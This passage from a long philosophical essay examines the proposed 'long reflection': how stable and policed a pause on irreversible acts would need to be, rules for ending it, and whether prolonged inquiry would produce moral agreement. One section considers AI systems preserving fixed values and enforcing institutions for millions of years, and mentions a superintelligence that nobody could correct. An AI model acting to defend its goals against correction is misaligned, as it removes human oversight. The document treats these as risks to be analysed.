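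Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls such an outcome permanent stagnation. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. His estimates also indicate how much would be lost. He thinks the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. A population of ten billion that stayed on Earth for the billion years it may remain habitable would live 10¹⁹ years in total, at most a million-billionth of that amount.

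However, not every endless pause would meet Ord's definition. If a majority could end the pause at any time but never chose to, Ord would presumably say that humanity had failed to achieve its potential, as he does of a bad path from which people could still turn back. Hanson's veto is worse because most people might want to leave the static world but be unable to.

Ord also sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum's entry on dystopia describes the three types. All of them could grow out of a long reflection:

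- In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. An authority that came to enjoy its power might keep the pause going for this reason.
- In a desired dystopia, most people want the system although it lacks nearly everything of value. Hanson's static world would be one if people came to love it and it really was a poor use of the future.
- In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system but nobody can escape it alone. For example, every country might prefer an orderly end to the pause, yet support the ban because it feared that a rival would reach the stars first.

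People in a desired dystopia would have the most trouble seeing that anything had gone wrong. They could also defend their situation, because moral views differ on whether a comfortable world that never leaves Earth is a catastrophe. The moral disagreements that led people to start reflecting would therefore also make them disagree about an endless pause.

### How stable the pause would have to be

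A toy calculation shows how hard it would be to avoid collapse over the longer periods. Suppose the chance that the pause collapses, b, is the same in every century. The chance of lasting n centuries is then (1 − b)ⁿ. If b is 5 percent, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, b would have to be about 0.1 percent.

| Length of the pause | Chance of lasting if the risk of breakdown is 5% per century | Risk per century that gives a 90% chance of lasting |
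|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 77% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 million years | practically zero | 0.001% |

The 5 percent figure is an illustrative assumption, and a generous one, since an institution with that risk would last 2,000 years on average, longer than almost any government has. At 0.1 percent, it would last 100,000 years on average, about twenty times as long as people have had writing. The risk might also change over time. It might fall as keeping the agreement became a habit, or rise as people forgot why their ancestors had made it.

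The answer depends heavily on how long the pause would be. A sturdy institution might plausibly last through the low end of Ord's "centuries (or more)". The 10,000 years that MacAskill suggested in January 2018 would need something much more durable than any state in history. By that September he was speaking of perhaps a million years, which belongs in the table's last row. The EA Forum Wiki also quotes the writer Wei Dai, who suggested "thousands or millions of years".

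The same durability makes the pause harder to end. If the pause could end only through a breakdown, an institution stable enough to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years would also have a 35 percent chance of lasting 100,000. A society with safeguards strong enough to finish the reflection would need a separate and equally dependable way to end the pause.

### What it would take to police a pause

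Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the most detailed picture of what strong enforcement might look like. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, more cities would be destroyed than civilization could endure.

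The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting to cause destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

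Filling these gaps would take much better policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, running it worldwide would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Governance between states would have to stop countries from using such weapons against each other and from refusing to monitor their own citizens.

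These powers would make a long pause much easier to maintain, and a society that had needed them to become secure would already have them when the reflection began. But Bostrom's argument supports using them only to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as an act that more than 99 percent of the population opposes. Mass murder meets that standard, but many people would admire settling another star or living to 200. A government that used the same cameras against would-be settlers would be enforcing a contested moral decision with much less consent.

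Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and that a majority could use it to impose its beliefs on people who had found refuge in anonymity. People who knew that everything they said was on the record might also become more guarded and conventional. He adds that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, its rulers might never permit experiments that could reveal a better way, and nobody could emigrate. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

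Because a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, Bostrom suggests that a society could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this would create a "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made means of oppression. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to approve each use, and to show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. Building the system carefully in calm times might even carry less risk of tyranny than rushing to build it during a crisis. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warned against relying too much on governance.

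The more groups that could break the ban, the more policing it would need. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each do something alone, the chance that at least one will do it approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose 1,000 groups could launch a ship to another star, and each had a 0.1 percent chance per century of doing so. The chance of at least one launch in the first century would be 63 percent. To bring that down to 0.1 percent, the authorities would have to cut each group's chance to about one in a million.

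More policing may also replace a likely collapse with a less likely but worse tyranny. In a hypothetical case, strict surveillance lowers the risk of collapse from 5 percent to 0.1 percent per century but adds a 0.1 percent risk per century that the rulers make their power permanent. Over 10,000 years, permanent tyranny and collapse would each have about a 9 percent chance, whereas without surveillance the pause would almost certainly collapse. If a tyranny would destroy all of the future's value, the surveillance is worth having only if a collapse would destroy more than about 10 percent of it. People who think humanity would choose fairly well even after a shortened reflection should therefore prefer to risk the collapse.

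### How much the ban would have to cover

Ord opposes a world government if the term means a politically uniform world with a single point of control, because he thinks it could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity could better reach existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop actors in one or two countries from putting everyone's future at risk. The options he sees range from small improvements to minor agencies, to changes to the UN Security Council, to entirely new institutions for the most important world affairs.

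This answers part of Hanson's objection. Ord doesn't want an authority that supervises daily life, and he compares the first two phases of his strategy to designing a constitution for humanity. But the minimum he describes covers only existential security. The long reflection adds a rule against acts that might be harmless to everyone now alive and are risky only because humanity might later regret them. Ord does not explain what constraints that rule would need, or who would enforce it against a country that considered its own reflection finished.

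Defenders can reply that the rule might cover very few acts. The clearest candidates are acts that physics makes irreversible. A self-copying probe could reach a distant galaxy and use its resources to make more probes, and because the universe is expanding, nobody who set out later could catch up. A radio message to another civilization cannot be recalled. Launching a superintelligence that nobody could correct would be just as final if it could defend its goals. Under a ban limited to such acts, people could go on changing their cities, families, religions and laws, and the government would have no reason to interrupt ordinary trends.

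The amount of surveillance needed to enforce even this short list would depend on how easy the acts were to hide. Large starships would take years to build and would be easy to see. A small self-replicating probe might be hard to detect, and a single launch would be enough to break the ban. The authorities might have to inspect every launch from the solar system, which is a lot of policing but far less than watching everyone on Earth. Messages would be harder to control, because anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could send one.

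Under a narrow ban, as Hanson's first step shows, culture would keep changing in ways that nobody could practically undo, so the people who finished a 10,000-year reflection might have little in common with those who began it. One response to Hanson was that this would be acceptable as long as society kept searching for the truth and strictly banned acts that nobody could reverse even in principle. But it is unclear which acts such a ban would cover. If people count a change as reversible however much effort it would take to undo, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible. If they cap the effort, some ordinary social changes will exceed the cap. Defenders of the proposal must either accept a world government or give up on keeping every option open, and the early descriptions leave unclear which they would choose.

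Some of Hanson's critics concede that a long reflection might be dystopian but argue that his alternative is worse. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future whose economy runs on ems, software emulations of human brains that people can copy and select for productivity. The blogger Scott Alexander compared it to *Brave New World* because both have little crime, enough food and full employment, but people care about more than material security. Critics concluded that Hanson dislikes the long reflection partly because he has little wish to steer the future by present human values. Hanson answered that the em world contains much that he values, probably more than the present world does. He would prefer it, without special constraints, to an eternal long reflection, and he doubts that the constraints people chose after reflecting would improve it.

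This exchange is about which bad future would be worse, and it does not address Hanson's predictions about enforcement and the veto. Even if the ems would abandon much that people care about, a pause might still require tyranny to prevent them. Another participant raised a problem of timing. Brain emulation and advanced AI may well arrive within a century or two. A reflection that starts only after humanity is secure, and then takes centuries, would come too late to decide whether to build them.

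Others doubted that people would find a static world hard to bear. For most of the human past, technology hardly changed over tens of thousands of years, and strong political movements today still want to slow or reverse change. This is some evidence that a pause could last. But Stone Age people were not holding back from things they knew how to do, so no authority had to stop them. If people do adapt easily to a static world, Hanson has more reason to fear they would never leave it.

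### Institutions that AI could keep stable

If AI systems come to run institutions, history may be a poor guide to how long those institutions can last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that would probably pursue them competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

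They reach this conclusion by considering how institutions usually fail. Rulers die and their successors want something different, but AI systems need not age. To keep later officials from misreading or reinterpreting the founders' rules, an institution could store its value system exactly in software and consult an unaltered copy of the original mind about doubtful cases. AI systems could also do the work of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. An institution could protect its records from disasters by keeping copies in many places. If it kept ten copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being lost in a century, and replaced lost ones every century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in 10²⁰.

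The remaining threats would come mainly from rivals as powerful as the institution, so it would have to dominate the world or secure the agreement of everyone who could challenge it. People would also need to know how to build AI systems that reliably hold to the goals they are given. If they got this slightly wrong, error correction would preserve the mistake along with everything else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be feasible and leave open whether anyone will do it.

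If they are right, a pause need not collapse. An AI-run authority could easily keep the risk of collapse within the 0.1 percent per century that a 10,000-year reflection requires, and perhaps meet the far stricter standard for a million years. But tyranny and an endless pause would both become more likely. Past tyrants needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might desert them, and a government with AI soldiers and police would not. Many regimes that nobody could overthrow ended because their rulers died or opinion slowly changed, but neither would end an authority that preserved its founders' instructions exactly.

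The founders could, however, instruct the system to stop. A system that might reliably enforce a ban for a million years could also end it on a particular day, whatever the people then in charge wanted. A great deal would then depend on instructions the founders wrote before, by their own account, they knew what was valuable. They would therefore have to settle very little beyond the ban and how it ends.

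### Rules for ending the pause

Hanson's veto comes from a rule that the pause continues until nearly everyone agrees to end it. The table compares that rule with some alternatives, using example percentages.

| Rule | Who can prolong the pause | Who can end it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends on a fixed date | Nobody | Nobody before that date | People are not ready |
| It ends if 75% vote to end it | Just over 25% | 75% | It never ends |
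| It ends if a majority votes to end it | Half | Just over half | It ends too early |
| It lapses unless 60% vote to renew it | 60% | Just over 40% | It ends too early |

A fixed date removes the veto completely, but the founders would have to choose it without knowing how long moral inquiry would take. As the date approached, groups that hoped to claim the nearest stars would prepare to leave, and some might go early to get ahead of the others. People would also be tempted to postpone the date. If a majority could do so at any time, the date would offer no more protection than majority rule.

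If people wrongly vote to continue the pause, they can correct the mistake at the next vote, but if they wrongly vote to end it, the probes leave and nobody can call them back. This favours a high threshold for ending the pause, especially because each new vote is another chance to end it too soon. The risk accumulates in the same way as the risk of collapse. If there were one vote per century, and each had a 5 percent chance of passing before people were ready, the pause would almost certainly end early at some point in 10,000 years.

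Requiring a second vote would reduce the risk of ending the pause too soon. A decision to end it could take effect only if another vote confirmed it fifty years later. If that vote also had a 5 percent chance of passing too soon, independent of the first, the risk would fall to 0.25 percent per century, and the pause would have a 78 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. In reality the two votes would not be independent, since many of the same people would take part and the same mood might persist. A gap of several generations would make them more independent, but it would also make everyone wait longer once they were ready.

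A high threshold also gives small groups power that can grow over time. Suppose a tenth of the population thinks the static world is sacred and teaches all its children to agree. If this group grows by 0.1 percent a year while the rest of the population stays the same size, it will pass 25 percent of the total after about 1,100 years. From then on it can block any decision that requires 75 percent support, even if it has never persuaded anyone else.

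Periodic review could tie the length of the pause to its purpose. One proposal is to measure how much people still change their minds in response to new information and other people's arguments, and to continue the pause for as long as they do. But people may stop changing their minds because they are bored or afraid, rather than because they have considered everything. Anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could also keep some doubts alive on purpose. *Reading List Preview* doubts that people could ever know the process was complete, since everyone might share the same mistake. It therefore recommends staying open to revision, which is hard to combine with an irreversible act.

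Even a sincere reviewer might always find a reason to continue the reflection. Stocker asks why people who could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. By then the project would employ many of the society's most respected people, and they would be the natural choice to judge whether it had finished. *Reading List Preview* also raises the concern that people who had reflected for a long time might come to explain all disagreement as a lack of reflection and lose sympathy for those who disagreed, which would make them poor judges of whether people impatient to finish had a point.

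The founders could also agree in advance on what would happen if there was no consensus. They might divide the resources of space between the main groups, or let everyone vote on a common plan under rules they had already accepted. A group that knew it would eventually receive a fair share would have less reason to break the ban. It would also have less reason to compromise, because it could wait for its share. But it could not hold everyone else back forever.

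A renewable term with a guaranteed fallback would meet Hanson's objection better than any single rule in the table. For example, the pause might last 500 years at a time and lapse unless 60 percent of people voted to renew it. The ban could also lapse in stages. People might first send probes that could not copy themselves, then wait for another vote before sending ones that could. A single vote, even a mistaken one, would then hold up or release only one kind of project.

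All these rules work only if the authority that polices the pause obeys them. A government able to stop every launch could ignore a vote or arrest the people who called it. A partial remedy could build on Bostrom's idea of requiring several independent parties to approve each use of a surveillance system. The founders could make the system shut down unless all those parties renewed their approval at the end of every term, so that one honest refusal would disable it. But that would bring back the danger of collapse, since a single party could also switch off enforcement once its own ships were ready.

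## Whether long reflection would bring moral agreement

Suppose a pause holds, nobody abuses it, and people spend thousands of years on moral questions. They could end up in any of four positions:

- They agree, and they are right.
- They agree, but they are wrong.
- They divide into lasting camps, none of which expects to change its mind.
- They keep revising their views and never settle.

At best, the long reflection would end in agreement on the moral truth. People could not easily tell this apart from agreement on an error, because in both cases everyone would be convinced and nobody would see a reason to wait. Agreement on an error is the most dangerous outcome, since people would act on it together and irreversibly. If people stayed divided into camps, the reflection would look more like a failure, but one camp might be right and could at least act on its view in its share of the universe.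 If people kept revising their views forever, they would have nothing final to act on, though each revision might still be an improvement.

The long reflection does not strictly need moral agreement, because Ord and MacAskill both accept compromise as second best. Lasting disagreement would be acceptable if the opposing camps could bargain. If morality has no objective truths, being "wrong" has to mean something weaker, such as holding a view that one would reject after better reflection.

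### What agreement would require

The fullest discussion of the question is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought. They call the best case WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence), in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good, and that understanding moves them to pursue it. The convergence would be incomplete if everyone knew the truth but few cared, or if only a powerless minority knew it.

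WAM-convergence requires people to promote the good *de dicto*, which means that they want to do whatever is best and would change course if they learned that they had misjudged it. Someone who helps the poor because she cares about them, and would carry on even after learning that something else would do more good, is instead promoting the good *de re*.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would reach moral agreement under "reasonably good conditions", in which nothing major, such as an early lock-in, stops them from creating an excellent future if they want one. They also assume that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, so agreement would have to be very close. Two groups might agree on nearly everything, but if one wants pure bliss and the other thinks bliss without achievement is almost worthless, each would consider the other's ideal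 future a waste. Anyone who thinks many different futures would be nearly as good as the best can accept much looser agreement, and has less reason to share MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism.

### Present agreement and past progress

People with very different world views agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many of their moral disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. This might suggest that humanity is already close to agreement.

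MacAskill and Moorhouse consider people's present agreement about what is good to be weak evidence that they would agree after long reflection. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while wanting them for different reasons. For example, hedonists think only pleasant experience makes a life good, and others think a good life consists in getting what one wants, but both groups want to cure diseases. With much better technology, they could move on from shared aims like this and create what they value for its own sake. The hedonists' ideal might be an unvarying bliss in which hardly anyone has a meaningful preference, and the other group would see little good in it.

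People also agree because disagreeing harms their interests. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups that no longer needed one another's trade or approval would have less reason to conform.

A third problem is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people's moral views to two walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may not be. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same destination. If some moral arguments are much better than their rivals, more reflection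 could bring people's views closer together. How close people's views are now is therefore a poor guide to whether they would agree after long reflection.

Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have changed enormously in a few centuries, but this may not show that long reflection would bring moral agreement. People today learned their values from that history, so they would probably approve of wherever it had led. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest several explanations for the trend that give no reason to expect it to continue. Liberal values may have spread partly by luck, and might not have done so if Germany had won the Second World War. They may suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have grown more alike because they wanted to trade and avoid war.

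The record also looks worse from some moral perspectives. A totalist, who judges outcomes by the total well-being they contain, could count smaller families as an enormous loss, because the United States would now have more than a billion people if the average American woman had never had fewer than four children. Someone who gives weight to animal suffering could point to factory farms, which did not exist in 1900.

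Even if the progress was real, its causes may not be enough to solve the problems that remain. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, organising and persuading others. Chickens cannot do that, nor can people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them. Engineers could design digital minds that never complained about servitude, even if the servitude was wrong. In 2018 MacAskill credited ethical reflection with helping to overcome past prejudices. If he was right, reflection can improve moral views, but it may have worked best when the victims could take part.

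### What better advice and abundance would change

Highly capable AI advisers could remove some causes of disagreement by correcting factual mistakes and pointing out errors of reasoning that people would recognise once shown them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person using AI to run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. They expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human.

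They still doubt that most people would come to agree on morality. People who start with different values and trust different methods could disagree without making any mistake of fact or logic. Others might want advice only within limits. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and an environmentalist or a religious believer might instruct an AI in the same way.

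Many people would not want to act on the views they would reach after long reflection. Someone buying a birthday gift for their partner may suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would no longer give the partner's interests special importance, but few people would change the gift for that reason. An adviser could try to explain the conclusion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. MacAskill's original proposal has an advantage here because people could work through the arguments themselves over thousands of years.

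Abundance might partly solve the problem of motivation. As people get richer, another dollar spent on themselves usually matters less, while another dollar spent on helping others may do nearly as much good as the one before. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(c) + a/1,000,000, where c is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and a is the number they spend on others. They will spend their first million dollars on themselves and everything after that on others. With a billion dollars, this fairly selfish person would give away 99.9 percent of it.

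The argument works only if selfish wants level off. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone might want twice as many blissful copies of themselves, or more galaxies than a rival. As evidence, they estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and give about $50 billion a year to charity, or roughly 6 percent of that income. The comparison leaves out money that billionaires intend to give away later, but it suggests that great wealth alone does not make people generous. Even people with selfless wants may be devoted to a mistaken ideology.

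Patience could also favour altruists over time, because people who care about future generations may save more and have more children. Their share of wealth and population could then grow without their persuading anyone. A long pause would give this process time to work, but it selects for patience, which can serve almost any goal.

### How the answer depends on metaethics

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their main argument against WAM-convergence on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. They reach a pessimistic conclusion whether or not moral realism is correct.

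If moral realism is correct, everyone is trying to discover the same truth, so agreement in belief becomes more likely. But a truth that does not depend on human wishes may be far from what people want and strike most of them as alien. Internalists think nobody can sincerely hold a moral belief without being at least somewhat motivated to act on it. If they are right, people who suspected the truth would be demanding might avoid learning it, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can hold a moral belief and feel no motivation to act on it, in which case a society could agree on the truth and ignore it.

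If moral realism is false, the gap between morality and motivation is smaller, but people have no shared moral truth to converge on. On a simple subjectivist view, an outcome is better for someone if they prefer it, and different people prefer different things. A more sophisticated subjectivist view considers what people would prefer after ideal reflection, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this still leaves too many questions open. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

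If the target is narrow, small chances of disagreement can add up. Suppose an ideal future depends on 20 questions, and two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each. If the chances are independent, the two have only a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all 20. But moral questions are connected, so people who agree on one may be more likely to agree on another, and the true chance could be much higher.

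MacAskill was more hopeful in the full version of his September 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. He said that if well-informed people failed to converge even after a vast amount of time, he would become "more suspicious" of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. He gave about a 50 percent probability to error theory, the view that all positive moral claims are false. He was most willing to defend a form of realism in which people learn that pain is bad by experiencing it.

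In his remark, he treats the long reflection as a test of moral realism. Suppose people begin with a 50 percent probability that moral truths exist. They expect an 80 percent chance of agreement if such truths exist and a 20 percent chance if they do not. If reflection then fails to produce agreement, the probability that moral truths exist should fall to 20 percent. But if they had expected only a 40 percent chance of agreement under realism, it should fall only to about 43 percent. MacAskill later argues that people might believe the moral truth without acting on it. This would make the test harder to interpret, because observers would have to judge agreement by what people believed and disregard how they chose to live.

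Agreement would also be hard to interpret, since humans might agree because they share an evolutionary history or learned from the same AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities: hardly anyone with different values would converge, only humans would converge, or many humans, aliens and AI systems would converge. They think the human-only case is less plausible than people usually assume, because shared human preferences are too vague to determine an exact ideal. If they are right, agreement between minds with very different origins would be much better evidence of truth than agreement between humans.

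A society that expected no convergence would have more trouble keeping its members patient, because a person who thinks others will never share their values has a reason to seek power before the pause ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people should give more weight to the possibility of broad convergence, because they can do more good if it is true. By their estimate, someone who began with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold would secure only about a millionth of the value they could achieve with all the world's power. The same person might do more by helping civilization survive and flourish if people would come to agree.

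Error theory gives people no reason to abandon the reflection. MacAskill told Perry that if nothing matters, people lose nothing by acting as if something does, so they can set that possibility aside when deciding what to do. Subjectivism is a greater difficulty for the proposal because, if it is true, things can still matter to people, but reflection may lead them to different answers.

### Choosing how to reflect

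A subjectivist who appeals to ideal reflection has to specify what makes the reflection ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examines this problem in the essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). Carlsmith considers the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. The view is attractive because it allows people to be mistaken about their own values even if no objective moral truths exist. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would no longer care about the puppy in the same way.

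A change of mind is easier to assess when it corrects a factual mistake than when it doesn't. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. Altruists who read it will consider it a revelation, but those who haven't may consider it brainwashing. Anyone deciding whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel has to judge which changes of mind count as learning and which count as damage.

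Giving people all the relevant information would not guarantee moral agreement. They might reach different conclusions if they learned the same things in a different order, and they would still have to decide how far to trust their intuitions when these conflict with a simple theory. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light but cannot explain why in terms a human would understand. The present Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies. He doubts there is a clear answer to whether the other version has seen something precious or gone astray.

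People could instead use whatever method of reflection they now prefer. But they may be undecided between methods, or may prefer one that fixes their beliefs before they have learned much. Using the method that their idealised selves would prefer is circular, because they would already need a method of reflection to work out what those selves would prefer. It is also not enough that people who use a method end up endorsing it. A procedure that brainwashed people into valuing only paperclips could also convince them that it was an excellent way to reflect.

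Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Different procedures for reflection may lead to the same values, and even if they don't, they may all rule out some options. For example, hardly any plausible version of a person would want to devote their life to eating bricks. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whose advice people can accept or refuse. He thinks people must at some point choose what to value, because no procedure can make that choice for them.

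A society could not begin a long reflection without some idea of what its members should learn and what counts as a good argument. This is a problem for MacAskill's hope of locking in as little as possible, even about the method of moral inquiry. The society could change these rules later, but it would need rules for changing them. It could also let several communities reflect in different ways and give more weight to conclusions that more than one reached independently. Someone would still have to choose which methods to include, and that choice would reflect values people already had.

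### Two coherent answers to one paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how careful people could keep disagreeing. It compares three possible worlds. The table gives each person's welfare as a number, with 0 for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The last column applies a critical-level theory with a threshold of 50.

| World | Population and welfare | Total welfare | Total after subtracting 50 per person |
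|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 500 billion |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 20 | 1,200 billion | 200 billion |
| B | 20 billion people at 70 | 1,400 billion | 400 billion |

Many people find all three of these claims plausible:

1. A+ is not worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because it has more welfare and shares it equally.
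3. A is better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life.

The claims cannot all be true. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+, which contradicts the first claim.

Suppose two groups start the reflection believing all three claims. One group gives up the third and becomes totalist. It ranks B first, A+ second and A last, by total welfare. It must also accept what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than A. For example, two trillion people at a welfare of 1 would have a total welfare of 2,000 billion.

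The other group gives up the first claim and adopts the threshold, so it ranks A first, B second and A+ last, as in the final column. It must also accept the unpleasant implication that creating one miserable person at −10 (a loss of 60) would be better than creating ten people at 40 (a loss of 100).

Both groups are now consistent. Each knows the other's argument and thinks the other has accepted the worse implication. More facts would not resolve the disagreement, because they already agree about who would exist and how well those people would live. If moral realism is true, at least one group is wrong, but neither can find its error by checking its own view for contradictions. A third group might keep all three claims and deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

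The disagreement becomes very serious once the groups can settle galaxies. Suppose they can create either 1,000 trillion people at a welfare of 10 or 10 trillion people at 100. The totalists value the larger population at 10,000 trillion and the smaller at 1,000 trillion, so to them, choosing the smaller one would lose 90 percent of the possible value. The threshold group values the smaller population at +500 trillion and the larger at −40,000 trillion, so it would rather create nobody than create the larger population.

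### Evidence from philosophers

Professional philosophers are the nearest thing to a group that has already reflected at length. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 of them at 99 departments in 2009, asking 30 questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes their larger 2020 survey, which repeated those questions. They invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it.

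Among those who answered the question in 2020, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent towards anti-realism. Of the three main theories of normative ethics, virtue ethics, which begins with good character, had 37 percent support. Deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, had 32 percent, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, had 31 percent. Some respondents endorsed more than one theory.

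Bourget and Chalmers measured change by comparing similar groups of departments in the two years and, separately, by comparing the answers of people who took both surveys. The table includes only respondents who endorsed a single answer.

| View | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
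| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |

Philosophers moved slightly towards realism, but they did not converge on a theory of what people should do. The chance that two randomly chosen philosophers from the departments endorsed the same one of the three theories fell from about 16 percent in 2009 to about 13 percent in 2020. Part of that fall may come from the later survey's design, which made it easier to endorse several answers.

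Individual philosophers seldom changed their minds much on any subject. Views within departments changed more, in large part because younger philosophers with different views joined. During a long reflection, opinion might likewise change mainly because one generation replaces another.

Experiments on order effects raise a further doubt about how philosophers reach their views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one death. One was Switch, in which the person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills someone else. The other was either Push, in which the person pushes a hiker into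 the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which the person pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor.

Across both groups, 24 percent of participants rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad when they saw Switch first, compared with 45 percent when they saw Push first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. The order affected philosophers no less than other people, and the researchers found no sign that it affected specialists in ethics any less than other philosophers. Among the specialists, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second.

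Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effect did not shrink. In another problem, about a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people, 79 percent of philosophers chose a risky plan when its results were described as deaths, but only 32 percent chose an equivalent plan when its results were described as lives saved.

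Order had less influence on general principles. In a 2012 study, it affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing as a means as worse than killing as a side effect. The later experiment did not reproduce this result. About 60 percent accepted the doctrine in either order. This gives some hope that theories are more stable than reactions to individual cases, although people often use those reactions to choose between theories.

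*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers. In their 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that among philosophers who refused to push, 84 percent would divert the trolley if they saw that question first, but only 67 percent would if they saw the pushing case first. They found no significant order effects in nine other pairs of related questions after correcting for the number of tests, so the trolley problem may be unusually sensitive to order.

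If order can affect a choice between two short cases, it might also affect which claim people give up in the mere addition paradox. But nobody in these experiments spent years on the question, and a 15-second delay is a very weak test of what centuries of discussion could do. The surveys cover 11 years, about 0.1 percent of a 10,000-year reflection, so the rise in support for realism in the departments can't be reliably extrapolated over that period.

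The surveys also cover mostly English-speaking philosophers in the analytic tradition, whose jobs partly depend on disagreeing with one another. Bourget and Chalmers think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The evidence shows that present training and a decade of ordinary professional work do not reliably produce agreement. It cannot show whether a disagreement is permanent or will be resolved very slowly, or whether people have to live by a value before they can judge it.

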